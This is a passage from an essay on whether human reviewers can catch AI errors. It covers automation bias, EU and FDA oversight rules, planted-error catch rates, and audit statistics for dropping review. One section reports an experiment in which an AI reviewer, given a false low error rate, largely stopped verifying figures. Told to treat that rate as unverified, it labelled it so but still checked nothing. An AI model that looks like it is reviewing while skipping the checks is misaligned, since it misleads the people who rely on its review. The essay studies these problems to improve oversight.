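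Having reviewers answer a question before they see the AI's answer gives them no new evidence about whether the AI is right. It makes them more likely to use what they already know, so it can help them with correctable errors. If the AI's answer is new to them, they will have either no answer of their own to compare it with or a wrong one they are more committed to because they gave it first.

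## Rules for deploying AI that follow from the evidence

### What existing rules assume about reviewers

Many organisations keep a reviewer because the law expects one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand the systems' limits, interpret and override the output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

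Knowing that an AI can be wrong may not protect reviewers much from automation bias. Participants in Skitka's flight experiment knew that the aid could make mistakes but still followed most of its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

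The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for policing and border control. If each person missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 4%, but the figure could be close to 20% if they found the same faces confusing.

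Organisations don't have to comply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The others could still include a test of how many errors overseers catch, which Article 14 doesn't require.

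In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to considering whether people can check the output. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions under which software for health professionals falls outside the rules for medical devices. One is that professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends giving them a plain-language account of the method, its data and its test results, along with relevant facts about the patient and a note of any that are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a doctor would probably not have time to review the basis. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*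 (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't made clear which decisions are too urgent.

The principle is sensible because it leaves the regulator to examine software that doctors can't check themselves. But the condition is about what the developer intends doctors to be able to do, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to test this with users. Developers don't have to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations. The physicians who edited AI-written replies to patients missed two thirds of the flawed ones, even though they could read every word.

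In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed framework that would rank each function by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Neither scale measures how easily the user could spot a wrong output. The FDA does recognise this problem for patients. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need tighter controls because people with little medical knowledge are less able to recognise errors.

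### Oversight and accountability

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight they require, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would instead have an agency justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green when they complain that official frameworks rarely address whether overseers can do what is expected of them at each decision.

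The trials and override records support much of Green's criticism, but hotline workers in Allegheny County did correct many scores that were too low. Since review works in some places and not in others, Green's demand for evidence about each use seems better than requiring review everywhere or abandoning it.

The main reply to Green is that a decision needs a named person responsible for it, even if that person catches few errors. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask that person to explain the decision and reconsider it, and a court can hold the person or their employer liable. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the banker Ryan Hildebrand calls for accountable people in the loop and says the main danger is managers "outsourcing judgement they are accountable for."

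But holding people accountable doesn't make them better at finding errors. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they can't really control. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that doctors' organisations have a similar worry and want the FDA to make developers responsible for these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The organisations have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they are right that a single doctor can't measure a product's error rate.

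It makes most sense to hold people accountable for what they control. A doctor can answer for how they examined the patient and what they did with the AI's advice, a developer for how often the product is wrong, and a hospital's managers for deciding to use it without a better way to check its answers. The doctor's signature then shows who made the decision, but doesn't count as proof that anyone has tested the AI's answer.

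### Sort output by checkability as well as by stakes

An organisation that sorts AI output only by stakes will send the most dangerous output to a human reviewer, whether or not the reviewer can judge it. Sorting also by whether a reviewer can check the output gives four cases.

| | Reviewer can check it | Reviewer can't check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Check a sample | Use it only in ways that are easy to undo |
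| **Serious harm if wrong** | Review every output, with enough time | Get an independent check first, or limit its use |

Some parts of a document can be easier to check than others. In the emissions tables, people caught most of the wrong digits but missed most of the figures that broke the rules. Naito notes that a reviewer must first work out whether each passage is a fact, a calculation, an inference or an opinion, because each needs a different test. In an AI-written report on a possible merger, for instance, an accountant could trace last year's revenue to the published accounts and recalculate the debt ratio, but could not check a forecast of sales in 2030.

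Sorting outputs takes time, and people will sometimes put one in the wrong category. They shouldn't rely on how sure the reviewer feels, since most of the programmers who missed silent defects were confident that their code was right. The share of similar errors that reviewers have caught before is a better guide.

### Ask for an independent check when the reviewer's knowledge runs out

When reviewers disagree with an AI that is usually right, they should have the case checked instead of overriding the AI. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer's overrides left only 88 right answers out of 100. The reviewer disagreed with the AI in at least 29 of every 100 cases, and a reliable check on those cases would have left at least 97 right answers.

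Correcting each error takes about 15 checks, or more if the reviewer and the AI sometimes give different wrong answers. That is a small burden if each check is a database search, but a large one if it is a biopsy. The check also does not help when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake.

Suitable checks include machine-checked proofs, tests based on a specification, laboratory measurements and original documents. If none exists, a specialist may be able to judge what the first reviewer couldn't, though that is still a person's opinion. Reviewers who insist on a check will also delay or reject some correct answers that nobody can check this way, so an organisation loses part of what it bought the AI for.

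### Give reviewers information the AI lacks

The hotline workers had heard the caller and could open the family's file. An organisation can give other reviewers a similar advantage by letting a doctor examine the patient before signing, or a programmer talk to the customer who asked for the change.

Gathering this information takes time, and some of it misleads people, as it seems to have misled the weaker bail judges. Managers can ask reviewers to record the reason for each override and later compare how the overrides turned out. If overrides based on a patient's earlier reaction to a drug usually turn out well and those based on a general impression don't, the hospital knows which kind to encourage.

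The organisation may also learn that the AI should have had the fact from the start. Withholding useful information to keep the reviewer useful would make the AI's answers worse. Once the AI has the information, the organisation should measure again whether review helps.

### Measure catch rates with planted errors

Few organisations know what share of errors their reviewers catch, because they don't know about the ones that got through. They can find out by planting errors in the output under review. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The consultant Leigh Coney, whom American Banker cites, proposes the same for banks and would share the results anonymously with the whole team.

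Scoring reviewers only on the errors they catch rewards those who reject everything, so managers also need to test them on work known to be correct. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) pairs a verified set of chemistry results with copies that each contain an error. In a small pilot, ChatGPT, rather than a person, reviewed the results. It found three of the five errors at first, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. But it also raised unfounded doubts about the correct version. In one case it noticed the error but still drew a wrong conclusion from the corrected figures, so it makes sense to score detection and repair separately.

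Managers need a fair number of planted errors to measure how well a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 47% to 83%. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a reviewer would have to check 1,500 cases to see 30. Results for a whole team will usually be more informative than a ranking of its members.

Managers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Copying real mistakes that were discovered later helps, but a high catch rate is still weak evidence that reviewers will catch an unfamiliar kind. Planting errors also uses reviewers' time, and someone must remove each one before it does harm. A planted overdose that reached a patient would be far worse than not knowing the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may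 reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure once it becomes a target.

### Do not count approval as evidence of correctness

A high approval rate may mean that the AI is usually right or that reviewers have stopped checking its output. An example based on Naito's account of undetected errors shows that the number of errors reviewers report can also be misleading.

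| | Before | After output doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs (5%) | 50 | 100 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 60 |

The same staff catch 40 errors in both periods, so a manager's monthly report would look unchanged while missed errors rose sixfold. The fall in the catch rate is an assumption, but rushed reviewers seem to become more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

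Using approvals to train or evaluate an AI system can make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans, developers treat the approvals as success, and the system then produces more such plans. They suggest checking approvals against independent measures of how well people oversee the system. An organisation that does this gives up its cheapest measure of quality and has to pay for audits or wait for outcomes.

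### Where no check exists, limit the action

When no check is available before a decision, the organisation can reduce the harm a wrong answer would do. For example, a retailer could try an AI's new pricing plan in three shops for a month and keep the old prices ready. Comparing sales with those in similar shops would then give it an independent check on the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting out in advance what an AI agent may do without approval, and requiring explicit verification before it does anything with serious consequences. Limits like these protect people even when the reviewer is tired or mistaken. They also slow the agent down, so a company loses the benefit it would have gained by acting on good advice sooner.

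A court never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. It could see more of these outcomes by releasing more defendants, but it would have to accept some extra misconduct. When an action can't be undone and its results will stay hidden, an organisation has little basis for relying on an AI judgement that staff can't check.

### How many clean audits justify dropping review

Review can use up much of the time an AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. An organisation that reviewed every output could do this work at most 3.7 times as fast, however fast the AI was.

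Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that checking a document takes 27 minutes and reveals any error, while an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the documents contain an error. If reviewers caught only half of the errors, the threshold would double to 9%. It would then be better to improve the check than to add more of the same review, because the higher threshold wouldn't make a 9% error rate acceptable.

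Audits can show whether the AI's error rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is q, the probability of finding no errors in n independent audits is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean audits, the error rate is probably no higher than about 3%. Lower limits require many more audits.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Clean audits needed |
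|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Lijo had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 write 140 short briefs with figures from company filings. A program checked every figure against the filings and found no errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 2.1%. This is below the 4.5% threshold, which takes about 67 clean audits to meet. Lijo concludes that review could have been skipped at these stakes.

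That conclusion assumes the briefs are independent, but Lijo acknowledges that they covered only 20 sets of filings. If briefs on the same filings always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 20 independent audits and the bound would be about 14%. The effective number of independent audits is probably between 20 and 140, so the case for dropping review is weaker than the figure of 140 suggests.

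Audits can also miss errors. Lijo's program had the right figures, but if an auditor overlooked half of the errors, the true bound would double, to about 4.2% for 140 audits. An auditor who misses the same kinds of error as the reviewer could pass any number of outputs containing them. An audit's result applies only to the same kind of task and the same version of the AI, so an organisation that drops review should keep auditing a sample and start again after a major change.

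Proving that an AI is good enough takes many audits. Even an AI whose true error rate was half the acceptable limit would have only about a 22% chance of getting through the required number without an error. One error in 140 audits raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 3.4%. For mistakes that could kill someone, an acceptable rate might be one in 100,000, and demonstrating it would take about 300,000 audits without an error. Few organisations could carry out that many, so most would have to keep some other safeguard.

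### What happens when reviewers get the wrong error rate

Lijo also tested how a reviewer responds to being told a false error rate for the AI. The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and no people took part. It could look up any of the nine figures in a brief, and it was told that each lookup took three minutes and that a missed error would lose 10 hours. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 12 of the 40 briefs, or 30%.

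The reviewer caught every error when the instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and in 29 of the 40 briefs it looked up none. It missed nine of the 12 errors, which left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the finished briefs. It corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so it missed errors only because it checked less.

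Lijo then added an instruction to treat claims about the AI's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3% figure unverified but checked nothing, and seven of the 12 errors went undetected.

The reviewer's behaviour followed from its instructions, since checking a whole brief isn't worthwhile if only 3% of briefs contain an error. People may respond less sharply to such a number, though we can't tell from this experiment how much less. But the students who received feedback on an assistant's answers also trusted it more when it had been right. An organisation should therefore not give reviewers a vendor's accuracy figure unless audits of the organisation's own work support that figure, particularly if the reviewer is an AI model.

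Telling reviewers the AI's true error rate can also reduce checking. In Lijo's mathematical model, reviewers who know the rate spend less time on each output as the AI improves, so the share of outputs with a missed error stays the same until the AI is good enough to use unchecked. Until then, a better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Tools that help reviewers find errors faster do improve accuracy. The model assumes that reviewers judge perfectly how much time each check is worth, so real reviewers will fit it only roughly.

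### Three examples

An AI agent makes a routine change to how a website displays dates. A programmer can write down a few required results, including one for 29 February, and run them as tests. If something goes wrong, the team can restore the old version. If a review takes ten minutes and catches half of the bugs, and a missed bug takes two hours to find and fix, review saves time only when more than one change in six has a bug. The team could then stop reviewing every change of this kind after about 18 clean audits. It should still inspect a sample for problems that tests don't reveal, such as duplicated code. It should also keep reviewing changes to payments or passwords, where a bug could do far more harm than two hours of lost work.

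An AI suggests that a tired patient has Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. The family doctor had suspected depression and has never seen a case of Addison's. The doctor's surprise and the AI's fluent explanation are both weak evidence about whether the diagnosis is right. A blood test can measure the patient's cortisol without relying on either. The doctor can also ask about steroid medicines missing from the record, because these can lower cortisol too.

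If only one in ten of the AI's surprising suggestions is right, the doctor will order ten tests for each case found, which may well be worthwhile for a dangerous but treatable disease. If the patient is collapsing and can't wait for the result, doctors can take the blood sample, start treatment, and stop it if the test rules the disease out. The hospital should record every result so that it learns how often these suggestions are right.

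When an AI agent proposes a battery material unlike anything the laboratory has worked on, nobody can check beforehand whether it will work, so reviewers' scores should carry little weight. The laboratory can decide what result would justify spending more, then make a small amount of the material and measure how much charge it holds after 100 cycles. Reviewers can concentrate on what they can judge, such as whether the experiment is safe and whether the measurement would reveal a failure.

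The laboratory can also test some rejected proposals at random to see whether reviewers are turning away good ones, but it would need many rounds to learn much. In the earlier example, reviewers rejected 66 of 100 proposals, and three of those 66 were good. Testing five of the 66 would turn up a good one only about a fifth of the time.

Reviewers may also face more proposals than they can read. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. In Naito's model, if review work grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review, measured by countable features such as pages and references. This avoids having an AI judge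 which submissions deserve attention, but it delays good proposals along with bad ones. The 30% growth rate is an assumption. A laboratory that runs its own agents can also ask them for fewer proposals.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

Even an organisation that follows all these rules will need people who can do the work themselves, if only to audit the AI, write specifications and take over when it fails. To preserve those skills, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. They would also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. Reviewers should not benefit from approving the output, and managers should remove targets that reward speed over scrutiny. They argue for these measures together but don't test them.

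Practice without AI also shows what reviewers would have answered alone, which most records of AI use don't include. An organisation that compares these answers with the AI's, and later learns which were right, can count the correctable errors and the added answers. It can then calculate whether review is likely to help.

Practice can lower accuracy or take extra time, depending on how people do it. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. If the doctor handled one case in 20 alone and acted on their own answer, the share of right decisions would fall by about 1.25 percentage points compared with always following the AI. The doctor could avoid most of that loss by practising on old cases with known outcomes, or by seeing the AI's answer before acting, but either would take extra time.

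Coney suggests bringing in outsiders because they haven't grown used to accepting the AI's work, but a newcomer may not know that a customer's accounts always look odd in December, or that a family has recently moved. A bank or agency that rotates reviewers too often may therefore lose the private information that made their overrides useful.

Users may also resist these measures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and every pause or question takes time from other work. Companies have a financial reason to cut the measures once the AI seems reliable. In American Banker's article, Patrick Hall of George Washington University expects constant pressure to remove the reviewers, because paying for both the agents and the people costs more than paying for the agents alone.
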